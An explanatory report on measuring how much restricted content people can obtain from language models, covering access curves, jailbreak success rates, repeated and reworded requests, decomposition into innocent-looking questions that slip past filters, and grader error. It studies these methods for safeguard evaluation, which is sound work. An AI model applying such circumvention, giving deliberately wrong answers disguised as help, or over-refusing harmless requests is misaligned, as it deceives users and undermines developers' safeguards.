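# Measuring how accessible restricted content is through language models

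## What effective access means and how to set up a test of it

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, restrict some of what the models write. A model will usually refuse to help someone make a biological weapon, and it may refuse to provide the full text of a novel still in copyright. Researchers have mostly judged these restrictions by sending a model requests it ought to decline and reporting the share it declined. That share is a poor guide to what a person could get from the same system by asking again, rewording the request or spending an afternoon trying.

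A system that refuses more requests can still provide more restricted content. Suppose two systems each receive the same 100 restricted requests. System A refuses 90 at first but answers all 90 if the asker (anyone trying to obtain the content, whether entitled to it or not) keeps rewording them, with the last answered on the tenth attempt. System B refuses 70 and keeps refusing them however they are worded. A looks stricter by refusal rate, at 90% against 70%, but after ten attempts per request an asker has all 100 answers from A and only 30 from B.

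Effective access is the probability that a given kind of asker obtains usable content from a given system within a given budget, where the budget is a limit on attempts, computation, money or time. To write it down, fix the asker and the system, and let T be the effort that a request drawn at random from the set takes before a usable answer arrives, with T infinite if none ever does. Effective access at budget b is then

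F(b) = P(T ≤ b).

Plotting F(b) against b gives the access curve, which shows the share of restricted requests fulfilled with at most b units of effort. The curve never falls, because an asker who can put in more effort can always do what an asker limited to less would have done. If effort is measured in attempts and every answer is either a refusal or usable, the refusal rate is 1 − F(1), which corresponds to the leftmost point on the curve.

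Drawing the curve for system A takes one more assumption, namely that ten further requests give way at each new attempt.

| Attempts allowed per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, share fulfilled | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| System B, share fulfilled | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The curves cross at three attempts. Someone who stops after two gets more from B, while someone who continues past three gets more from A, so which system is more restrictive depends on how many attempts the person makes.

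A single measurement at a larger budget can also hide differences between models. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of restricted requests for which a stated method, within a stated budget, obtained the content. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once and the other on the tenth try, so with ten tries allowed, both score 100%. Curves also cross in practice. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training, using an automated method that rewrites a request after each failure. At low computing budgets, the method succeeded less often against the original model. At higher budgets it succeeded more often against the original, and after ten queries it had succeeded on 98%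 of requests to that model and 75% of requests to the retrained version.

For human askers, the natural unit of effort is time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a curve of this sort as the main output of a safeguard test. For each hired tester, the curve relates hours spent getting round the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates.

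Blocking measures, such as the refusal rate, record whether the system refuses. Friction measures record how many attempts, or how much money, time or delay, it takes to obtain the content. On the access curve, a blocking measure is a height at one fixed level of effort, while a typical friction measure is a distance along the horizontal axis, such as the effort needed to succeed on half the requests. System A reaches that point at five attempts, and system B doesn't reach it at any number of attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that computer security has long rated systems in this way, by their "work factor", the amount of computation an intruder needs to break in. Scholars of internet censorship also use "friction" to mean obstacles that slow readers down without stopping them.

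### Safeguards that refuse, and safeguards that cost time

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop people who are already using the model from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep people who would seek such output off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep these defences working as new attacks appear.

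A refusal rate mainly measures the system's safeguards. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate models that screen both requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to supply what these safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across most restricted requests to a given system. Finding one changes the shape of the curve, which has a long flat stretch while the asker searches and then climbs steeply.

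Bans make later requests harder to send without changing the answer to any single request. In the deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the authorities. Identity checks at sign-up make it hard to open another account. Suppose system A banned an account at every fifth refusal and a new account took two days to obtain. Collecting all 100 answers would involve 450 refusals, and therefore 90 replacement accounts and 180 days of waiting. A's refusal rate would still be 90%, and its attack success rate at ten attempts would still be 100%.

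Banning testers during a test wastes most of the testing time. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose leaving accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding time to their score for each ban. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try.

Patching also adds delay. In the same proposal, the developer collects jailbreaks that the classifiers catch, that people post online or that outsiders report for a reward, and retrains the models on them every 24 hours. An asker who has found a working jailbreak may have to find another the next day. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay, which in effect sets a minimum price. A test can easily miss the effect of patching, because a tester with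 a fresh universal jailbreak could make every request on the list before the next update, whereas a real asker could use only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues suggest patching during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### The kinds of content

What counts as "usable" depends on what the asker is after, and so does the question of whether a high curve is bad news.

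An answer containing hazardous content, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, is usable if it is accurate and complete enough to act on. The developer wants the curve for this content to stay as low as possible and rise as late as possible. Politically censored content is material about events, people or opinions that a government or company wants to keep from readers. A person who gets it has often done nothing wrong, and an observer who thinks the censorship is unjustified will see a higher, earlier curve as the better result.

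Copyrighted text is useful for testing because the tester can compare the output with the original. Models also seem to behave least consistently when asked for it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent models the same requests twenty times under varying settings and called a request unstable if fewer than sixteen of the twenty answers got the same label. By that standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

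Under age limits, what a model should restrict depends on who is asking. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, describes that model as applying age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. A test of such limits needs at least two curves for the same system, one for a teenager and one for an adult, and the limits succeed if the gap between the curves is wide. The right restriction on some hazardous material also depends on who is asking, since a university virologist may have good reason to see material that a stranger should not.

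### Choices that move the result

The observed rate of harmful answers depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the other factors: the procedure for drawing out the content, the rule for scoring it, the assumed adversary and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Testers therefore have good reason to follow the UK AI Security Institute and write down before the test what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and on what assumptions.

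Choosing the wrong requests is probably the most damaging mistake in setting up a test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier evaluation. The models in that evaluation had answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first attempt, without a jailbreak, and between 80% and 94% in a few categories, including adult content. But many of the requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Including requests like these raises the left end of the curve and makes a system look more open than it is. It also penalises a developer for answering questions that it should answer.

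Even when every request in a test set is restricted, the mix of topics can make the results misleading. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that testers took about five hours to break a model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful categories. In one model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, harassment required the most computation and cybercrime the least, with about a fivefold difference in the amount needed to succeed on half the requests. A developer could therefore publish a low curve or a high one for the same product by choosing which topics to include. Clymer and colleagues want specialists in the particular danger to write the requests, covering each stage of the harmful project in the proportions a real wrongdoer would need, and they want the team that builds the safeguards never to see them. If the real requests are too dangerous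 to give to testers, the developer can use milder ones, as long as it can show that the safeguards refuse them just as thoroughly.

The result also depends on who is asking. Clymer and colleagues worry about a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, but they would deliberately hire more capable testers. These would be specialists who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success and hold no shares in the developer. They could use the internet and other AI models, and attempt the easiest requests first. Their curve should lie above any novice's, which suits a developer who needs an upper bound on risk. It is poorly suited to other purposes, such as testing whether secondary-school students can get an honest account of a censored event. A curve based on professional jailbreakers will make the censorship look far weaker than it is for those students.

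*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much an attacker's skill matters. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled jailbreaks from publicly known components, 1,000 at random and 500 under expert direction, and ran them against four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five weapons and cyber domains. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the study left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, so this result holds only for fixed attacks.

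A test should describe the product as exactly as it describes the asker. The model's name is not enough, because the same model can be used through a consumer app with filters and account checks, through a programming interface that lets the asker change settings, or on the asker's own computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, are particularly hard to protect because users can switch off the filters and undo the refusal training with few resources, and the developer can no longer patch anything. Access to fine-tuning, where customers train the model further on their own data, can also create gaps in its protections.

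Settings can affect access even when everything else stays fixed. Temperature, for example, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Consumer apps normally fix it, while programming interfaces often let the user set it. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two older Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests under 49 different settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all of them, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. Two products could therefore have the same refusal rate but quite different access curves because only one lets the user change the temperature.

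Model versions change quickly, and not always for the better. Under expert direction, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found as many as before or more in the other four domains. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify the final version, so its result describes a configuration that the public may never have used.

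To judge whether an answer is usable, a tester compares it with the answer of a reference model, which is the same or an equally capable model without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer. Without such a reference, a test tends to count anything that is not a refusal as a success, which makes the curve too high. A reference weaker than the tested system has the same effect, because a mediocre answer will match it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since the information may be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding, and this applies even to an answer with a full score. The reference is harder to choose for politically censored content. A developer may have removed the material from the training data, in which case removing the safeguards would not restore it,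 so the better comparison is an equally capable model from a developer that is not under political pressure to censor.

Graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes need not cancel out. If a system's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the grader undercounts on one system and overcounts on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

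The budget, or number of answers allowed per request, determines how much of the curve a test measures. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against a model and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method was allowed 392 answers per request, while the other was allowed one. At a 1% chance per answer, 392 answers produce at least one success 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392), so much of the difference could come from the budget. They also sent the 160 requests described above, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model fifty times each at a high temperature. It answered 83% of them at least once. The earlier evaluation had reported 31% for a single try. It used a different grader, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the pattern matches system A's.

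Repeated trials are easy to confuse with an asker's budget of attempts. A tester repeats a trial to estimate how likely it is to succeed, while an asker repeats a request to get the content. If a tester runs each request five times and counts it as successful when any run succeeds, the result measures access with a budget of five attempts. Averaging over the five runs instead measures access with a budget of one.

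Averaging over repeated runs matters because a model's response to the same request can vary. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label between refusal, partial answer and compliance over twenty runs, partly because of noise in the grading. For one of the models, a single run matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures. Much larger commercial models may well be more consistent.

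A test needs the most trials when nothing gets through. Kaur calculates that if one request in a hundred would succeed, it takes 299 independent trials before the chance of seeing only refusals drops below 5%. If one in a thousand would succeed, it takes about 3,000. Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n to measure how far a clean result in n trials should shift someone's belief between a harm rate p and a rate half as large. With 520 trials, the size of a widely used request set, and p at one in a thousand, the ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence.

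That System B "never" answers the requests it refuses was therefore an assumption that no tester could confirm. If a tester tried each of its 70 refused requests ten times, all 700 attempts would be refused. Even if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, which real ones are not, those refusals would still be compatible with a success rate of 0.4% per attempt. At that rate, someone who scripted 500 attempts at one of those requests would have about an 87% chance of getting an answer.

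## Scoring a single answer when the refusal is partial

The access curve treats each answer as either usable or not, but many answers fall in between. A model may explain half of what someone asked for, leave out the part that matters most, or give a fluent answer that is wrong. The tester has to decide how complete and accurate an answer must be to count as usable, and that decision can raise or lower the whole curve.

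### The forms a non-answer takes

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) classify how chatbots avoid political subjects. They call it hard censorship when a model openly declines to answer, and soft censorship when it answers but leaves out something important. They use "censorship" loosely, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a company meant to suppress anything.

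The three forms of hard censorship are error messages, canned refusals and refusals that the model composes itself. Researchers can spot a canned refusal because the same wording comes back for quite different questions. Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned refusals come from filters around the model, while composed refusals come from the model's training and vary somewhat at random. If so, asking the same question again should help more with a composed refusal than with a canned one. Researchers who monitored chatbots over long periods have also found that systems can redact an answer or cut it off partway.

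To see how common these responses were, the team tested 14 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, all now well out of date. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini, one with its default filters and one with most of them off. The team asked each model to describe each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Another model compared every reply with the person's Wikipedia page and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

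Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals and another 8.8% were mismatches, mostly replies that described somebody else. At least 12.1% of replies would therefore have left the asker without a usable account, and a refusal rate would have counted little more than a quarter of them. Noels and colleagues leave the mismatches out of their censorship figures, reasoning that a company is unlikely to train its model to make things up. That is reasonable for a study of censorship, but the motive makes no difference to effective access, because the asker has nothing usable either way.

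The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about Russian-born figures. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default filters refused often overall, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a restriction, since answers saying the model didn't know the person also counted as refusals.

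Omissions are harder to measure than refusals, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would have contained. Noels and colleagues compared each model's description of a person with those from other models. A judge model noted any credit or blame in each description under three sets of norms: the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned an accusation or credit, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. In English, 310 figures in the group "other developed countries" had at least one criminal accusation that met this threshold, and GPT-4o left one out for 9% of them. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot, so its refusal rate alone would make it look more open than it was.

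The 80% rule can miss an omission shared by all the Chinese models. Three of the 14 models were Chinese. If all three left out an accusation that the other eleven mentioned, only 79% of the models would have mentioned it, and the method would record no omission. The samples were also small. Only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had any accusation that met the threshold, so a single omission would move a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Noels and colleagues also warn that a mostly Western panel may overstate how much other models omit. A tester could avoid relying on consensus by listing the expected facts in advance, but would then have to justify which facts the list included.

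### Scoring an answer by its parts

Lists of this kind are already used for hazardous content. *Measuring the LEAK* (Staples, Cook and Hakak, 2026) proposes a score called LEAK, for "Level of Exposed Actionable Knowledge". It splits what the asker wants into weighted components and scores the answer by how far it exposes each one.

Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep a sourdough recipe secret, but a customer gets part of it anyway. The simplest way to score the answer is to multiply the weight of each part of the recipe by how much of that part was exposed, then add up the results.

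| Component | Weight | Exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make the starter | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Which flours to mix | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Oven temperature and baking time | 0.2 | 0.5 (temperature only) | 0.1 |
| Shape of the loaf | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.5 |

The answer scores 0.5, but the customer can't make the bread, because sourdough doesn't rise without a starter. An answer that explained only how to make the starter and shape the loaf would also score 0.5, but a customer who bakes regularly could probably guess the rest. Adding up the parts assumes that more of one can make up for less of another, which isn't true for many tasks.

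One fix is to cap the score when an answer lacks something essential. The UK AI Security Institute does this when it grades laboratory protocols written by models. On its ten-point scale, a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. The Institute also checked selected protocols in a laboratory, which is about the best evidence a tester can have that scores are accurate.

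*GuidedBench* (2025) takes a simpler approach, in which a judge marks each expected point as present or absent and all points count equally. This avoids arguments about weights, but it means that in a bread recipe, the shape of the loaf counts as much as the starter. *GuidedBench* considered giving extra weight to points that are more harmful together, but found this impractical because many questions have no such clear structure.

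Even a good score needs a cut-off before it can be used in an attack success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the published cut-offs for JADES, an automated judge that scores weighted sub-questions. With three categories, the boundaries between failure, partial success and success are 0.25 and 0.75. With two, the boundary is 0.25, so half a sourdough recipe would count the same as a whole one.

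The choice of scoring method matters more when more answers are partial. Suppose ten requests produce answers scoring 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The success rate is 70% with a cut-off of 0.25 and 20% with a cut-off of 0.75. The average score is 0.4, the same as for a system that fully answers four requests and refuses six.

The access curve can take account of this if it states the cut-off. Let T_q be the effort that passes before an answer scoring at least q arrives. The curve for that cut-off is

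F_q(b) = P(T_q ≤ b).

A tester who has already scored the answers can draw this curve for a low q and a high q with almost no extra work. The gap between the two curves shows how much partial answers matter for that system, and if it is wide, a single success rate would mislead.

### What a jailbreak does to the quality of the answer

An answer can cover every component and still be worse than the one the model could have given. This loss is hard to measure with real hazardous requests, because judging a weapon design takes rare expertise and outsiders seldom have an unrestricted version of the model to compare with. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers.

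They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition problems. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, they either instructed the model not to discuss the subject or trained it to refuse. The instruction alone led the 70-billion-parameter version to refuse 99.6% of the school problems. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safeguards and reworded the maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking. Because rewording alone might make a problem harder, they also wrote matching versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version Claude could solve.

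The team then applied eight types of jailbreak and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀.

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and A₁ is the accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions the model answered.

The tax was highest, at 92%, for a method that uses a second model to keep rewriting the request. Llama 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a loss of that size leaves it solving about eight in every hundred. Other methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Retraining the model to answer again largely restored its accuracy, which means it had kept the ability. How often a method got past the refusals did little to predict how much it reduced accuracy. The tax was about the same for larger and smaller models, and it was not consistently higher on harder problems.

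On Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least two methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy for any method was 26%. That loss is measured only on the questions the model answers, so a tester has to combine the two figures. A method that got answers 99% of the time and lost 26% of the accuracy would deliver 0.99 × (1 − 0.26), or about 73%, of the correct answers available from the unrestricted model, while a test that counted only refusals would report 99%.

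Maths may not be a good stand-in for everything people want from a jailbreak. One slip in a calculation ruins the answer, while a persuasive scam email can still work with a clumsy sentence. Some of the loss may also come from garbled questions. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting models to leave the question unchanged, but the models may not have complied. Someone using the same method would also be affected by the garbling, so a measure of effective access should include that loss.

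The UK AI Security Institute appears to have found the opposite. Its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But its testers counted a jailbreak as successful only if its answers were accurate, and they kept searching, for minutes on some systems and hours on others, until they found one. Nikolić and colleagues used well-known methods largely unchanged, and some of those also preserved accuracy. Both findings can be true if low-tax jailbreaks exist and skilled people can find them. A novice who copies a method from the internet may get bad answers, while an expert will search longer and get good ones. A tester who reports a tax should therefore say which methods produced it, since the tax on the same model can range from almost nothing to 92% depending on the method.

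### Knowledge assembled from acceptable answers

Scoring answers one at a time misses people who piece together restricted content from several answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a would-be fraudster doesn't have to ask how to cheat the elderly. Several innocent-looking questions could supply the same knowledge, and a model might be right to answer each one.

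Their alternative is to measure how much the asker learns. Take a question with one correct answer that the developer wants to withhold. Let p₀ be the probability that the asker gives to that answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much more confident the asker has become. Multiplying by p₁ shrinks the score when the asker still knows very little at the end. Without that factor, going from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as going from 10% to 90%.

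In the experiment, a small model queried a larger, more knowledgeable one, and a filter screened both the requests and the replies. The test used biology and chemistry questions that this filter flagged as unsafe. The small model either tried to jailbreak the larger one into answering outright, or sent it related questions and inferred the answer from the replies. With Mistral 7B as the small model, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for the related questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. If the logarithms are natural and the small model starts with equal probabilities for four options, those figures correspond to final probabilities of about 81% and 55% for the right answer.

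The related questions also set off the filter less often than the jailbreak did, averaging 0.34 times per attempt in biology compared with 1.15. A typical attempt took six exchanges. The pattern was the same when a different small model asked the questions. Three of the four comparisons between the methods were statistically significant, all but chemistry with Mistral. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a long procedure.

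A tester who graded each reply separately could have drawn an access curve close to zero for this system. To catch the leakage, the tester has to grade what the asker knows when the budget runs out. The tester also has to choose an asker with a realistic level of knowledge, because an expert can infer more from the same replies.

Preventing this kind of leakage makes a system much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues show that if each reply leaks at most ε on average, and the replies are independent, then k replies leak at most kε. One way to enforce such a limit is to withhold replies at random. Suppose the worst possible reply would leak 1 unit, and the developer wants ten replies to leak at most 0.1 in total. Each reply may then leak only 0.01 on average, so the system can answer only 1% of the requests to which it applies the rule. People with legitimate questions on the same subject would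 be refused 99% of the time.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to reduce the chance of error to δ: log(1/δ)/I, where I is the information that each reply reveals about the target. For a 1% chance of error, that is 14 queries at half a bit per reply and 133 at a twentieth of a bit. A system that leaks a little in each reply will therefore have a curve that stays low at first and rises later, even if it never gives an answer that a reviewer would object to.

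### Information that is already public

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in 2026. OpenAI objected to the test, raising the question of whether an answer counts as restricted when anyone could look up what it contains.

The leakage score only partly accounts for what the asker could have learned without the model. If the asker already knew the fact, p₁ equals p₀ and the score is zero. If the asker did not know it but could have found it in a minute, the score counts the fact in full, unless the tester lets the asker search the web before the first measurement. Allowing that search seems fairer for hazardous content. Nikolić and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot tell whether an internet search would have helped the asker as much as the jailbreak did.

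People who can look up public facts can't always put them together. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the other group did.

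Scoring answers for accuracy can conflict with excluding public information. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge that splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each. The judge accepts a step as correct only if it finds supporting sources, so the answers it rates most highly are those whose steps someone has already published in some form. A tester who used this judge and then excluded public information would have very little left to count.

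It is better to score what an answer contains separately from whether that content is available elsewhere. The tester can score the content first, then give the same tasks to people who have a search engine but no chatbot, and report both results. The difference between them is what the chatbot adds. A company that wants to know whether its model followed the rules needs only the first result, because a rule against helping someone who has announced a plan to hurt people can cover even public information such as a street map.

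Tests of political censorship need a different comparison, with a search engine that the censored reader can use. An honest account of a suppressed protest may be easy to find in most countries but unavailable in the one where the protest happened. Treating that account as public would exclude the content that the test is about.

### Errors by automated judges

Expert graders are too slow and expensive for thousands of answers, so most tests use a model as the judge. Early studies often used a cruder method, counting any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reported that existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgments, partly because jailbreaks tended to make the models less capable. Its own judge scores refusals as zero and rates other answers on how specific and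 convincing they are.

Mu compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, counting partial successes as successes. On the larger set of 400, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT's judge agreed 89.5% of the time. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did noticeably worse. JADES's developers had compiled the larger set, so it is reassuring that JADES also came first on the smaller one.

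A judge's high agreement rate can hide many mistakes. The smaller set contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and 257 were failures. A judge that marked every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, yet about a third of the answers it passed were failures. Calculating from Mu's figures gives about 30 failures that it passed and about 18 of the 73 real successes that it missed. Its measured success rate would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because most of these mistakes cancel out.

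These errors would not cancel out on a well-defended system. Mu's figures imply that JADES identified about 90% of the real successes in the larger set. If only 1% of a system's answers were real successes, a judge with those error rates would give a success rate of 6.6%, and six out of every seven answers it counted as successes would be failures. The excess would probably be smaller in practice, since a plain refusal is easier to grade than a near miss. Still, anyone reporting a success rate of a few per cent should have people check the answers counted as successes.

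A judge can also match the human labels well and still be easy to fool. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from an earlier experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, in which models gave harmful-looking but deliberately wrong answers instead of refusing. Someone who receives such an answer has been refused without knowing it. Five judging set-ups passed between 57% and 96% of these answers. JADES passed 79.2%, and StrongREJECT's judge passed 95.5%. Web search lowered a simple model judge's rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%. The new judge from Wu and colleagues still passed 42.2%. Nobody checked each answer separately, so a few may have been correct by accident, but that could hardly explain rates this high. The human labellers in Mu's data may not have checked whether the answers were true either, in which case a judge could agree with them and share their mistakes.

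Wu and colleagues also tested whether judges detect steps in the wrong order, using 137 how-to guides from wikiHow. They shuffled each guide in two ways, one that left the procedure workable and one that broke it. Among the guides it had passed in their original order, StrongREJECT's judge changed its verdict on 1.5% of the broken versions. The simple model judge changed its verdict on 71.9% of the broken versions, but also on 26.6% of the workable ones, so part of its higher rate came from inconsistency. The new judge changed its verdict on 61.0% of the broken versions and 9.6% of the workable ones.

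Wu and colleagues applied their judge to answers that earlier benchmarks had counted as successes, and it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sample on three of the four benchmarks. They acknowledge that the rejected answers may still be safeguard failures, because the model should have refused and did not. Those answers matter less for effective access, because a wrong procedure is not usable.

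Judges that score components have had less testing. Staples and colleagues checked theirs on 41 components from requests about phishing, car theft, malware and bullying. Text-similarity methods had trouble telling malicious content from harmless discussion of the same subject. Language models did better, with 80% to 98% accuracy at separating components that should score high from those that should score low. The best, a small Qwen model, got 40 of the 41 right. That is a good result for telling high from low, but it doesn't establish that an exposure score of 0.5 means half the useful detail.

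Judge error has already kept one major benchmark from publishing some of its results. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight systems for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) and gave each an overall grade, but withheld each system's results by hazard type. It had decided to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error. Its judge made more mistakes than the target allowed and returned only "violating" or "non-violating", so any margin would have reflected only sampling error. MLCommons also had only 24 original requests per hazard, which it reworded many times. With 24 independent requests and a true rate of 50%, the margin is about 20 percentage points either way, even with a perfect judge.

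## Measuring access over repeated and reworded requests

Someone who gets a refusal can ask again. Chat systems normally choose each word partly at random, so the same message can be refused on one attempt and answered on another. A small change of wording can also change the result. A tester who grades one answer per request measures only the success rate after a single attempt, which is the first point on the access curve.

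Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original wording and at an ordinary temperature. The model fulfilled none on a single try. When the team sent each request 100 times, a fairly strict automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A team member who read the answers without fixed criteria put the figure at about 42%.

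### Success within k attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula applies to a single request, and it can badly mislead a tester who uses it on an average across requests. Suppose systems C and D each fulfil 10% of 100 requests on a single try. C has p = 0.1 for every request, while D has p = 0.5 for 20 requests and p = 0 for the other 80.

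| Attempts allowed per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C, share fulfilled | 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |
| System D, share fulfilled | 10% | 15% | 19% | 20% |

A tester who put system D's average success rate of 10% into the formula would predict 88% after 20 attempts, when the true figure is 20%. If attempts are independent, the formula overstates access whenever some requests succeed more often than others. Extra attempts add little to requests that already succeed often, so the easy requests can't make up for the hard ones.

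Estimating p separately for each request tends to understate access over many attempts. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The tester would then record p = 0 and predict that the request never succeeds, although someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get an answer.

Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, a request that the model never fulfils still has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 answers. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases gave Llama 2 a success rate of 100%, and a trained classifier gave 80%. Some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Checking by hand takes fairly little work here, because a person only has to find one real success per request.

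### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Few testers can make thousands of attempts per request, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results from fewer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request and found that success rates at different numbers of attempts fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. However, the slope varied between models and methods, and nobody could predict it in advance.

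Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the line by the variation between requests. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It can describe a set in which most requests nearly always fail and a few nearly always succeed. Under this assumption, the share of requests still unfulfilled after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A tester who has made n attempts per request can then predict

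success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

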